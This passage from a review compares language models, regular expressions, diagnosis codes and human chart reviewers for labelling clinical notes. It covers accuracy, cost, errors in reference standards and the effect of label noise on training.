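A larger model, GPT-4.1 (2025), was also less accurate than the regular expressions at identifying activity. Privacy rules barred sending the real notes to commercial services, so the researchers tested it on 100 synthetic notes. It labelled 29 of 67 unrelated notes as being about activity, and its F1 was 0.68. The published F1 for the regular expressions is 0.99, but the underlying counts seem to have true positives and true negatives swapped, and correcting this gives 0.97. GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because the researchers reused prompts they had tuned for Mistral. Five of the six activities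 it missed were housework or gardening, which the examples in the prompt did not include. The instructions for durations left less room for interpretation, and both GPT-4.1 and the regular expressions found all five durations without a false positive.

These results show that detailed patterns can be worth developing when the notes are short and uniform. They are weaker evidence about language models in general, because the only model with its own prompts was small.

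### Findings that need context

Some words are poor search terms for any regular expression because they have more than one meaning. The French word for gout, "goutte", also means a drop, as in eye drops. Bürgisser, Chalot and colleagues (2024) chose gout to test a language model partly for this reason in *Large language models for accurate disease detection in electronic health records*. A regular expression can exclude the most common phrases that use the other meaning, but someone has to think of each one.

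Experts who know the notes well can still write rules that beat a model. In *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) looked for features of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder affecting several organ systems. They developed one set of rules and three language-model pipelines on one physician's notes, then tested all four on a second physician's notes. The rules were ahead at first, but their performance fell by 8.8% on the second set of notes, compared with 4.4% to 5.1% for the models. After the researchers adapted the pipelines to the second physician's vocabulary, the rules were ahead again.

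Rules can be revised to fit the vocabularies of two specialists, but a hospital-wide study may use notes by hundreds of people, and nobody will revise the rules for each of them. The models' smaller drop therefore probably matters more in large studies than the rules' higher final score. The choice also depends on the disease. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did as well as carefully written rules or better at identifying the type of Crohn's disease and the patient's age at diagnosis.

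*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between a model and rules. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer, while the rules answered 45.4%. But these rules only searched for fixed strings of text and ignored context, so the 50-point gap shows how much of the information a plain word search misses. We can infer little from it about how a model would compare with rules like those for neurofibromatosis.

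Average accuracy also hides large differences between questions. Systems ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% accuracy in identifying whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery. This requires knowing the order of events, which may be spread over months of notes. Clinicians judged that even the best model made a clinically significant error in 2.9% of its answers.

The rules took under a tenth of a second per question. Llama-3.1-70B took up to 20 seconds and needed as much as 148 gigabytes of graphics memory, which few hospitals have to spare. Qwen3-30B was almost as accurate, at 95.1%, and answered within 9 seconds. Storing its parameters at lower precision cut peak memory from 62 to 21 gigabytes, while accuracy fell to 94.1%. But the same kind of compression, at 8-bit precision, reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B to 65.1%, so a hospital should test the exact version it intends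 to run.

### How close are language models to clinicians?

Older and smaller models tend to label too many patients as positive. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used models from 2024 to repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to hospital in Calgary. The reviewers had recorded which other diseases each patient had.

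| Model | Mean sensitivity | Mean PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The smallest model has high sensitivity, but most of its positive labels are wrong, so sensitivity alone is misleading. The largest model found nearly the same share of true cases with far fewer false positives. Phi-4 missed more cases than the largest model but had a slightly higher PPV.

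Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues published a broader benchmark, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, in November 2026. They asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes from two American institutions. Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, 72.5%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o within two points. The commercial models date from 2023 and 2024 and the open ones are of similar age, so the results describe an older generation of models despite the publication date.

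The task was also loosely defined, because the prompt did not ask models to separate current conditions from past ones. Only one person labelled each note. Performance varied widely by condition, with the commercial models reaching an F1 of about 93% for high blood pressure and 76% to 77% for drug abuse. An average over 29 conditions therefore gives little idea of how well a model will label any one of them.

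Newer open models improved mainly by producing fewer false positives. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* compared two models on 500 notes. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a PPV of 0.63, while gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a PPV of 0.89. F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

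The same newer model, gpt-oss-120b, matched specialists in interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models between February and August 2025 on ten yes-or-no questions about the clinic notes of 100 patients. gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate model at 97.5%, and the three physicians averaged 96.2%. Six other models did not differ significantly from the physicians, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, scored 70.2%.

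In this study, simple questions worked badly as prompts, so a physician turned each one into a list of rules, such as counting a prescription for the drug nintedanib as evidence of the disease. The physician then revised the prompts until they gave the right answer for all ten development notes. The models did worse when they had to choose among seven disease categories. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell to 91.1% on that task, but nobody had refined the prompt for it in the same way.

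The comparison slightly favors the physicians, because they were scored against a consensus they had formed themselves. All the annotators had trouble judging whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse, and the models were mostly 80% to 90% accurate on this question. Some notes reported more coughing in one section but described the patient as stable in another.

A newer model is not always a better annotator. In the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Medical training does not always help either. MedGemma 27B was the best model for French diabetes dates but did far worse than general models on German stroke records.

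### Stroke complications without a structured field

Those records come from the German Stroke Registry, which follows patients who had a clot removed from a brain artery through a catheter. Staff record common complications in structured fields and describe others in free text. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, used language models to sort 9,146 of these entries into 89 categories covering complications, procedures, findings and earlier illnesses.

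On 300 entries not used in development, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 96.5% (95% confidence interval 94.6% to 98.1%). Qwen 3.5 27B, which ran locally, reached 90.5% (87.5% to 93.5%). These are the most recent models compared here, so their results are a better guide to current performance than the 72.5% from the benchmark of older models. However, the entries were much shorter than hospital notes, which makes the task easier in some respects but also gives the model less context.

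The scoring also favoured GPT-5.4. Two clinicians labelled each entry independently, but they saw GPT-5.4's labels before agreeing on the final answer. On an earlier set of 1,000 entries, GPT-5.4's score rose from 88.3% against the initial annotation to 92.4% against a version that a senior neurologist had reviewed with model labels on the screen. Some of the neurologist's changes probably corrected real errors, but others may have copied the model's mistakes.

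The researchers then counted complications, excluding deaths, in the whole registry. Each complication counted once per patient at each of four time points.

| Where the complication appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Structured fields only | 6,736 |
| Both structured fields and free text | 732 |
| Free text only, although a comparable field exists | 1,345 |
| Free text only, with no comparable field | 7,546 |

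More than half of the complications (54%) were therefore only in the free text. Most of these had no structured field, and pneumonia, urinary tract infection and delirium were among the most common. Pneumonia affected 2,094 of the 18,069 patients. Staff could have entered 1,345 complications in a field but did not. Including these raises the structured count for the same complications by 19.6%.

These numbers reflect what staff wrote down, which is not quite the same as what happened. Some categories include suspected diagnoses, and the heart attack category includes patients with only raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Centres that document more thoroughly will appear to have more complications.

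Asperger and colleagues did not test regular expressions, which would have required writing patterns for 89 categories of abbreviated German text from 30 hospitals. A language model is easier to justify for this task than for extracting a single score from a standard report.

### Language models compared with diagnosis codes

Many researchers would otherwise use diagnosis codes, so codes are often the more relevant comparison. *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,088 patients from a heart catheterisation registry who were admitted to hospital in Alberta in 2015. It used a small model based on Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, to label three conditions from the notes.

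| Condition | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 55.4% | 88% | 63% | 77% |
| Diabetes | 27.7% | 91% | 86% | 71% |
| High blood pressure | 65.9% | 94% | 32% | 72% |

The model had higher sensitivity and negative predictive value than the codes for all three conditions. The reference standard combined the registry's diagnoses with administrative codes, which probably biased the comparison toward the codes, so the model's lead in sensitivity may be larger than it seems.

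But the model achieved this partly by labelling too many patients positive. Based on its error rates, it labelled about 85% of patients positive for high blood pressure. Labelling everyone positive would have given a PPV of 66%, only six points below the model's. The instructions are a likely cause. The prompt told the model to look for drugs that lower blood pressure, which many heart patients take for other reasons. A separate rule used a threshold of 140/90 for blood pressure readings in the notes, which a sick patient in hospital can exceed without having chronic high blood pressure.

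Lee, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Application of EMR data-based LLM-based Disease Identification Framework* that a newer model, Phi-4, did better on the Calgary charts, outperforming code-based labels in every disease category. They also used each set of labels to predict death in hospital, with an AUC of 0.66 for the codes, 0.71 for the chart review and 0.76 for the model's labels. The last figure does not prove that the model was more accurate than the reviewers, because labels from the notes can reflect how severe a disease is, which helps to predict death even if the labels are no more correct about whether the patient has the disease.

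The case for using a language model is strongest when diagnosis codes are sparse. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a study of emergency department notes, labels from diagnosis codes had an F1 of 45.1%, lower than that of every language model tested. Clinicians describe symptoms in the note, but coders often record only the disease that explains them.

A model may add nothing when a disease is well coded, as with eosinophilic oesophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. In the validation set of *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, codes alone had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the model's diagnosis. The difference could be due to chance, and in the development set the model scored higher (0.86, compared with 0.80 for codes). Accepting a case if either source was positive found the most cases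 in the development set, with a sensitivity of 0.91 compared with 0.75 for codes alone.

A language model can also read the codes. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on the insurance claims, the clinical notes or both for 309 cancer patients with a code for interstitial lung disease. Some cancer drugs cause this condition, so drug-safety researchers need to identify it reliably. Two lung specialists had reviewed every patient. The table compares the models with published rules that use claims alone.

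| Method | Data | Patients labelled positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule with the highest PPV | Claims | 4.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claims | 15.9% | 89.8% |
| Published rule that needs no specialist's code | Claims | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Notes | 49.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Claims and notes | 24.3% | 100.0% |

From claims alone, the small Qwen model labelled three times as many patients positive as the strictest rule, with a similar PPV, which matters for insurance databases that have no notes. With the notes, the 32-billion-parameter model labelled about 152 patients positive, of whom 120 had the disease. The less strict rule labelled 158 patients positive, of whom 102 had the disease.

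The 100% PPV comes from 75 patients, so the true value could be as low as about 95%. It is also the best result from 36 combinations of model and data, all tested on the same people. Across all 36, the models' PPV averaged 14.3 percentage points higher than that of the less strict rule, which is a more dependable measure of their advantage.

### Combining patterns and models

The most common combination uses a pattern to select passages for a model to judge. In the Alberta study, a clinician chose keywords for each condition, and the model received only the sentences that contained them. Pan and colleagues had already narrowed the documents by running the model on up to 200 records of each type and keeping the types in which it most often found a case. The records held 551,095 notes, or about 178 per patient, so running the model on all of them would have been slow on a single graphics processor.

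Running a keyword filter before the model saves money in proportion to the text the filter removes. The keyword filter for diarrhoea in Palacios and colleagues' study kept about 8% of the notes. At one cent per note, that would reduce the cost of labelling 91,453 notes from about $915 to $71. However, both steps miss cases. If the filter passes 95% of true cases and the model identifies 95% of those, the combination finds only 90%. The filter should therefore be broad, covering misspellings, abbreviations and treatments as well as the name of the disease, since the model can reject false matches later.

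A pattern can also check the model's answer afterwards. Morgado and colleagues discarded any coronary measurement that did not appear in the report exactly as the model had returned it. They intended this to remove made-up values, but it also removed correct ones where the model had corrected a typo, and PPV fell slightly for some models. The check helped only when the model had to use a fixed output format. With that constraint, GPT-OSS returned many more made-up values, and the check raised its PPV from 0.66 to 0.86 and its F1 from 0.72 to 0.79.

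So a check of this kind is useful if the model often invents values, but may do harm if it rarely does. *PHENO-RAG* reports that gpt-oss-120b combined with regular expressions gave the best results on 100 liver cancer cases. The median F1 was 0.92, but F1 ranged from 0.98 for earlier treatment to 0.80 for metastatic disease.

Another option is to have the model write the rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* describes a test in which two models from 2025, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, had to turn published definitions of five conditions into database queries. The definition of acute kidney injury, for example, involves finding creatinine rises of at least 50% and grouping them into episodes over consecutive days.

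The model then runs once for each definition instead of once for each note. The resulting rules take little computation to apply to millions of patients, a clinician can read them before use, and no patient's text has to leave the hospital. They still have the usual weaknesses of rules, and someone must review them. In *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, Lotspeich and colleagues asked a model for search terms to fill gaps in a health index. The terms matched 514 diagnosis codes, and at least one of two clinicians approved 421 of these (82%). The rejected codes included pulmonary hypertension, a disease of the lung's blood vessels, which the clinicians did not consider relevant to the index.

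A third design sends only doubtful cases to the model. These might be reports for which a pattern returns "unclear", or patients with a middling score from a method such as PheNorm. Suppose rules label 85,000 of 100,000 patients with 98% accuracy and the other 15,000 with only 70% accuracy. If a model labels those 15,000 with 90% accuracy, total errors fall from 6,200 to 3,200, and the model reads only 15% of the records.

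The remaining errors include 1,700 among patients whom the rules labelled with confidence, and the model does not review these patients. For a rare outcome, these errors may matter most. If a patient's disease appears only in the notes, a code-based rule will confidently label that patient negative. This design is worthwhile when the rules' errors fall mostly among the cases they mark as uncertain, as they may for a score in a radiology report, but it is a poor choice for conditions that coders often miss.

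### When the extra cost is worth paying

Running a model often costs little compared with the time people spend developing rules. In the lung disease study, asking one question about one note took one to two seconds and cost from less than $0.001 to $0.11, depending on the model. Ten questions cost from about half a cent to $1.05 per note. *PHEONA* (2025) reports that manually reviewing the relevant terms in the record to identify acute respiratory failure took about six months. With a language model, clinical experts needed a week to gather information for the prompts and a day to check the results.

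Asking a model several questions in one request saves time. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model extracted 14 items from each of 40 synthetic letters. Using a separate request for each item took 46 minutes in total. Requesting all 14 items together took under 4 minutes, and accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. A person took 134 minutes and was 98.0% accurate. Real notes are messier than synthetic letters, so the time saving is more likely to carry over to them than the accuracy.

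Suppose that writing and testing a regular expression takes two weeks longer than writing a prompt, at an extra cost of $4,800. If the language model costs $0.11 per note, the regular expression becomes cheaper after about 44,000 notes. If the model costs $0.001 per note, the regular expression becomes cheaper only after 4.8 million. For a single study of a few thousand patients, the price of running a model is therefore rarely a good reason to avoid it, unless privacy rules require the hospital to buy its own hardware.

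Regular expressions make more sense for a value that clinicians write in a standard way, especially if the software must process every new report for years. A language model is the better starting point for findings that clinicians describe in many ways, or for a long list of outcomes that would each need their own rules. Combining a broad filter with a language model suits large archives in which few notes mention the outcome. If the existing codes are accurate, as they were for eosinophilic oesophagitis, the money may be better spent on reviewing more charts.

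## How reliable is the manual annotation they are judged against?

Researchers calculate an automatic annotator's accuracy as if the reference standard were right, but the people who produce that standard make mistakes too. Two reviewers may agree on as few as 70% of labels or on more than 90%, depending on the question and the length of the record. When researchers re-examine a language model's apparent errors, some turn out to be errors in the reference standard.

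### How to do a chart review well

Reviewers need written criteria that define the outcome, list the documents to read and explain what to do when evidence is missing. It helps to try the criteria on a few records first. In *Extended-release Injectable Buprenorphine Initiation in the Emergency Department*, two researchers tested their form and manual on 10 records and then adjusted them. Research assistants practised on five records at a time and were retrained after any discrepancy, until there were none.

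Ideally, two reviewers label each record independently and a third person settles their disagreements. Because this doubles the work, some teams do it only for the questions most prone to error. In *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions*, researchers chose four such questions in advance, including whether the notes recorded a conversation about the patient's goals.

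Reviewers should also not know which answer would suit the study. The three reviewers in *Traumatic Injuries in Sexual Assault Patients in the Emergency Department* did not know the hypothesis. The two physicians in *A diagnostic accuracy study validating cardiovascular ICD-9-CM codes in healthcare administrative databases* knew the diagnosis they were checking. The researchers argue that this caused no bias because the physicians worked independently, but both could still have leaned towards confirming the code. The physicians' kappa of more than 0.9 on 20 charts may be partly due to this shared knowledge.

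Some records do not support a yes or a no, so reviewers need an "undecided" option. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) has an "ambiguous" label for cases such as shorthand with several valid readings. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) offered four answers ("yes", "no", "uncertain" and "not mentioned") for recorded calls with patients in a heart trial. For the question of whether the patient had been admitted to hospital, 16% of the labels were "uncertain" and 8% were "not mentioned".

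Researchers have to decide what to do when annotators abstain. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of a blood cancer, a senior haematologist settled the question if only one of the two annotators had abstained, and the researchers dropped it if both had. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the hardest questions, so the scores may be too optimistic for the full set of records.

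### How often reviewers agree

In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist labeled 100 notes for 17 features, such as weakness and falls. Despite written definitions and joint training, they disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 labels (9.7%). In Williamson and colleagues' anaphylaxis study, the reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 and 0.63.

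Reviewers can agree well on average but barely agree on some questions. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, two research nurses read the same 50 charts, and their kappas for 30 conditions ranged from −0.04 to 1.00. A low kappa for a rare condition may come from only a few disagreements. But in the main study only one nurse read each chart, so no second reading could catch errors on the less reliable conditions.

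Exact agreement is harder when annotators choose from thousands of labels. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) asked two rheumatologists to assign SNOMED CT codes to diagnoses in outpatient letters. SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary with more than 100,000 codes for clinical findings. Both rheumatologists coded 291 lines of text. A panel then agreed on the correct codes for 102 diagnoses, and the researchers used these codes to score the clinicians and a commercial coding program.

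| Exact matches | All lines | One diagnosis | Several diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician with clinician | 73% | 82% | 8% |
| Clinicians with panel | 78% | 88% | 21% |
| Software with panel | 62% | 77% | 0% |

The comparison favours the clinicians, because both clinicians sat on the panel and the panel could see their codes. Many mismatches were minor. For example, two codes for different subtypes of arthritis are equally useful to a researcher who only wants to know whether a patient has arthritis. The panel judged 98% of the clinicians' codes and 88% of the software's to be at least acceptable.

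### Why reviewers disagree

Vague definitions are a common cause of unreliable annotation. The nurses' study dropped "other neurological disorders" because the category was too broad to apply. *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which covers articles rather than charts, reports that adjudicators corrected about a third of the audited data-sharing labels, largely because annotators had interpreted the definition differently. It also cites a review that found error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data for a systematic review.

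Reviewers have to guess when information is missing. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* reports low sensitivity and specificity for hepatitis A, most likely because the data included orders for hepatitis tests but not their results.

Annotators can easily overlook something in a long record. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors in training and a medical student to extract data from records with a median of 279 notes. The annotators took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient, or about two seconds per note, so they can't have read everything. They agreed with each other on 70% of items, and 68% of their answers matched the reference standard. When they instead corrected a language model's answers, with the supporting passages on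 screen, 89% matched.

A single clinician set the reference standard in that study. When independent reviewers agreed with each other, their answer matched the clinician's only 81% of the time, so some of the reviewers' apparent errors may be the clinician's. But the 89% match suggests that most were the reviewers' own, unless the model led them into the same mistakes as the clinician.

Fatigue probably contributes as well. Hier and colleagues point out that looking for 17 features at once demands sustained attention, which makes omissions likely. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Surgeons reviewing breast cancer records over seven months recorded 11 survival events, compared with 41 for a language model, but the two processed different patients, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

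Even an attentive reviewer with a complete record may have to make a clinical judgement, such as whether low blood pressure came from an allergic reaction or an infection. A second reader will catch many oversights, but more readers won't clarify a vague definition or supply a missing test result.

### What errors in the reference do to a score

*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in data that hospital staff had entered for a research database on radiotherapy. A medical physicist checked the entries for ten patients with prostate cancer against their notes, and about 7.5% needed correction. Most corrections concerned dates, which notes often repeat or give only in part.

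If nobody had corrected these entries, an annotator that was always right would have scored 92.5%. For yes-or-no labels, the score of any annotator is

score = 1 − a − r + 2s,

where a is the annotator's error rate, r is the reference's error rate, and s is the share of records that both get wrong. Shared errors raise the score because the two wrong labels match. With r at 7.5%:

| Annotator | True accuracy | Score |
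|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 92.5% |
| Wrong on 5% of records, none shared with the reference | 95% | 87.5% |
| Wrong on 5% of records, all shared with the reference | 95% | 97.5% |
| Repeats every error in the reference | 92.5% | 100% |

An annotator that learns from the people who made the reference can pick up their errors. Shi and colleagues trained their model on calls labelled by the same team that labelled the test calls. At one hospital, the model matched the reference on 92.3% of labels, compared with 83.4% for four trainee radiologists. The model may have interpreted the calls better than the trainees, but it could also have learned the team's labelling habits.

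For rare outcomes, a reference can be very accurate overall and still distort the scores of annotators judged against it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients had the outcome, and the reference misses 10 of them and wrongly includes 10 others, which makes it 98% accurate. An annotator that identifies all 50 true cases and no others matches only 40 of the reference's 50 positives, so its measured sensitivity and PPV are both 80%.

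### Re-examining disagreements between people and models

Hier and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with their reference standard and found 83 apparent false positives and 22 false negatives. On a second look, 45 of the 83 were probably correct, because the note contained evidence that was missing from the reference standard. The others included symptoms that had resolved and features inferred from a drug.

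Against the original reference, the neurologist was right on 95.8% of labels, the student on 94.5% and GPT-5.2 on 93.8%. This comparison favoured the neurologist, who had also settled the disagreements with the student. Crediting GPT-5.2 with the 45 labels would raise its accuracy to 96.5%, higher than either person's original score. But the second review covered only the apparent false positives, so it could only help the model. It would have missed any errors among the 1,595 labels on which the model and the reference agreed.

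Annotators' mistakes are also counted as model errors outside medicine. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that 13 of the 31 errors attributed to GPT-4o were made by the annotators. It warns against simply raising the model's score to reflect this, because nobody had rechecked the labels on which the model and the annotators agreed.

In *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues (2025) built the reference by comparing GPT-4o's answers with a human annotator's. They accepted any answer on which the two agreed. When the two disagreed, a physician who did not know which answer came from whom chose one or supplied another. The human scored 95.4% and GPT-4o 96.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

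This saves the physician time, but any error that GPT-4o and the human share becomes part of the reference. The shared error then counts as correct, and another model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 94.7%, may therefore have been closer to the other two than it appears. The physician could also consult a separate copy of GPT-4o, and this may have favoured GPT-4o's answers.

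People and models miss some of the same errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), researchers planted factual errors in medical texts, and both the annotators and GPT-5 missed 35 sections with planted errors. GPT-5 also flagged 389 sections in which no annotator had found an error, whereas the annotators found only 8 that GPT-5 had missed. Adjudicators confirmed errors in most of the 834 sections they reviewed, so using the model to look for errors the annotators had missed was worthwhile.

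The safest approach is to check agreed labels too. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of mental health records, people reviewed all 15,891 extracted events, whether or not a model had flagged them. The model missed 169 of the 175 events that people flagged for overly specific time labels, even though the total counts of timing errors were similar (608 by people and 602 by the model). If a full review is too expensive, a random sample of the agreed labels would at least show how common shared errors are.

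How disputed labels are presented to adjudicators also matters. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians independently recalculated 50 clinical scores for which the original and newer labels differed, and could abstain if the text lacked the necessary information. Adjudicators who work out the answer themselves are less likely to be swayed by a plausible explanation from the model.

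### When the reference is itself automatic

Kembu, Morandini and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Truly Multilingual?*, scored six small language models on 8,223 Italian records, using regular expressions as the reference standard. The regular expressions therefore have a perfect score by definition. A model that finds a case they missed is marked wrong, so the scores can't show that a model is better than the regular expressions.

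Labels derived from the patterns can still reveal gross failures. Qwen2.5 3B found none of the patients whom the patterns had labelled positive for any of five conditions, and OpenLLaMA 3B apparently labelled everyone positive. Errors in the patterns are unlikely to explain such extreme results. Simple accuracy hides the problem, however, because the patterns were positive for an average of about 28% of records across the five conditions, so a model that always answers "no" scores about 72%.

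Two clinicians then read 100 records that the patterns had labelled negative for all five conditions. The labels were correct 92.2% of the time, ranging from 99% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to 80% for high blood pressure. Because all these labels were negative, a model that always predicts "no" would also score 92.2%. The sample shows how often the patterns miss a condition in such records, but not how often their positive labels are wrong. A fair comparison would also need records with positive labels.

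A language model can also serve as the reference. In *Standardized patient profile review*, GPT-4 labelled 25,000 possible cases of rheumatoid arthritis for about $900 and judged 360 of them to be real cases. Against these labels, an existing set of rules had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a PPV of 56.5%. But if GPT-4 wrongly labelled 0.5% of the non-cases positive, about 120 of the 360 would be false positives. The comparison is useful for finding records on which the rules and the model differ, but people need to check a sample of GPT-4's labels to estimate the rules' real accuracy.

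### What happened and what the record contains

A label can match the medical record and still be wrong about the patient. Shi and colleagues could measure the difference because the trial's committee used both medical records and calls to establish who had died or undergone invasive coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries using a catheter.

| Annotator | Compared with | Agreement on death | Agreement on surgery or angiography |
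|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Labels from the calls | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| Model | Committee's decision | 99.8% | 53.2% |
| People who labelled the calls | Committee's decision | 100% | 56.4% |

The model labelled the calls almost as its human annotators did, but the calls were a poor source of information about angiography. Staff had asked about "surgery" because patients might not know the technical term, and in 31% of calls the subject was never discussed. Even the human labels identified only 64% of the patients who had had angiography. The calls were sufficient for identifying deaths, because death is much harder to misunderstand or leave out.

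Information can also get lost between the note and the database. Nachbar and colleagues checked the notes of 24 patients whose database entry lacked the date of a baseline assessment of physical functioning, and found the date for 23 of them. Their language model had suggested a date for all 24, but only 14 were correct. A value missing from the reference may therefore still be in the note, but the value a model extracts may be wrong.

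An annotator can only find events that are in the records. If a hospital's records contain 80% of the strokes its patients have, and an annotator finds 95% of the recorded ones, it finds only 76% of all strokes. Measured against a chart review of the same records, the annotator's sensitivity would be 95%. To detect the missing strokes, researchers need another source, such as insurance claims, a disease registry or other hospitals' notes.

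## What do label errors do to a model trained or tested on them?

A model can tolerate many errors in its training labels, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of patients. Errors in the test labels are a bigger problem, because they can make a model look much better or much worse than it is. In both cases, the number of errors often matters less than whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

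### Random errors and the size of the training set

In the simplest case, every label has the same probability t of being wrong, whatever the patient's diagnosis or record. Write a positive label as +1 and a negative one as −1. If the correct labels in a group of similar patients average μ, the labels with errors average

(1 − t) × μ + t × (−μ) = (1 − 2t) × μ.

The errors multiply the signal by 1 − 2t but do not reduce the scatter of individual labels. Detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many patients, so matching m clean examples takes about m / (1 − 2t)² noisy ones.

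| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,235 |
| 10% | 1,563 |
| 15% | 2,041 |
| 20% | 2,778 |
| 30% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 25,000 |
| 45% | 100,000 |

At a 50% error rate, the labels are no better than random guesses, and no number of them is enough. Below about 20%, the number of extra labels needed is manageable, because an automatic method can usually label two or three times as many patients with almost no extra effort.

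### Keyword labels for diabetes and heart attack

Agarwal, Podchiyska and colleagues (2016), in *Learning statistical models of phenotypes using noisy labeled training data*, used this rule to justify XPRESS, their system for training models on keyword labels. They calculated that 2,026 correctly labelled records would be enough to bring a model within 5 percentage points of the lowest achievable error rate, with 95% probability. If 15% of the labels were wrong, it would take 4,135 records.

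They tested the system on type 2 diabetes and heart attack, using the records of 1.2 million patients at Stanford. For each condition they collected synonyms from medical vocabularies and removed ambiguous ones, such as "MODY", a different form of diabetes. A patient was a silver positive if a note contained one of the remaining terms, unless the mention was negated or referred to a relative. Patients whose notes contained none of the terms were silver negatives.

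This produced more than 32,000 possible cases of each condition, but Agarwal and colleagues trained each model on only 750 positives and 750 negatives. The models were penalised logistic regressions with more than 23,000 features from notes, prescriptions, laboratory tests and diagnosis codes. For the evaluation, clinicians reviewed separate charts, 304 for diabetes and 188 for heart attack. Half of the patients in each set were cases.

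| Condition | Method | Accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Keyword labels | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Diabetes | Model trained on them | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | Published rules | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Heart attack | Keyword labels | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Heart attack | Model trained on them | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Heart attack | Published rules | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Both models had a higher PPV than the labels they learned from. This can happen because a model predicts the label from the rest of the record. For example, a stray mention of diabetes might make a patient a silver positive. If that patient takes no diabetes drugs and has normal blood sugar, the record resembles those of the negatives, so the model gives it a low score.

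For diabetes, however, the model was only as accurate as the keywords. The published figures imply that the keywords found nearly all the cases but wrongly labelled about 23% of the non-cases. The model wrongly labelled about 10% of the non-cases but missed about 12% of the cases. The heart attack model improved on the keywords, reducing false positives from about 23% to 15% of non-cases while still finding about 93% of the cases. The PPVs would be much lower in an ordinary population. If 10% of patients had diabetes, the diabetes model's PPV would be about 50%.

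The sample-size rule does not fully explain these results. The models were trained on 1,500 records, fewer than the 2,026 the calculation required even with clean labels, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The rule also assumes that cases and non-cases are equally likely to be mislabelled, but almost all the errors for diabetes were false positives.

The rule is more useful for choosing between sources of labels. When Agarwal and colleagues searched all note types for heart attack keywords, 34% of the labels were wrong, compared with 15% when they searched only discharge notes. At those rates, the full set of notes would need to provide nearly five times as many labelled patients to be equally useful. For diabetes, restricting the search lowered the error rate by only 2 percentage points, which did not justify losing training cases.

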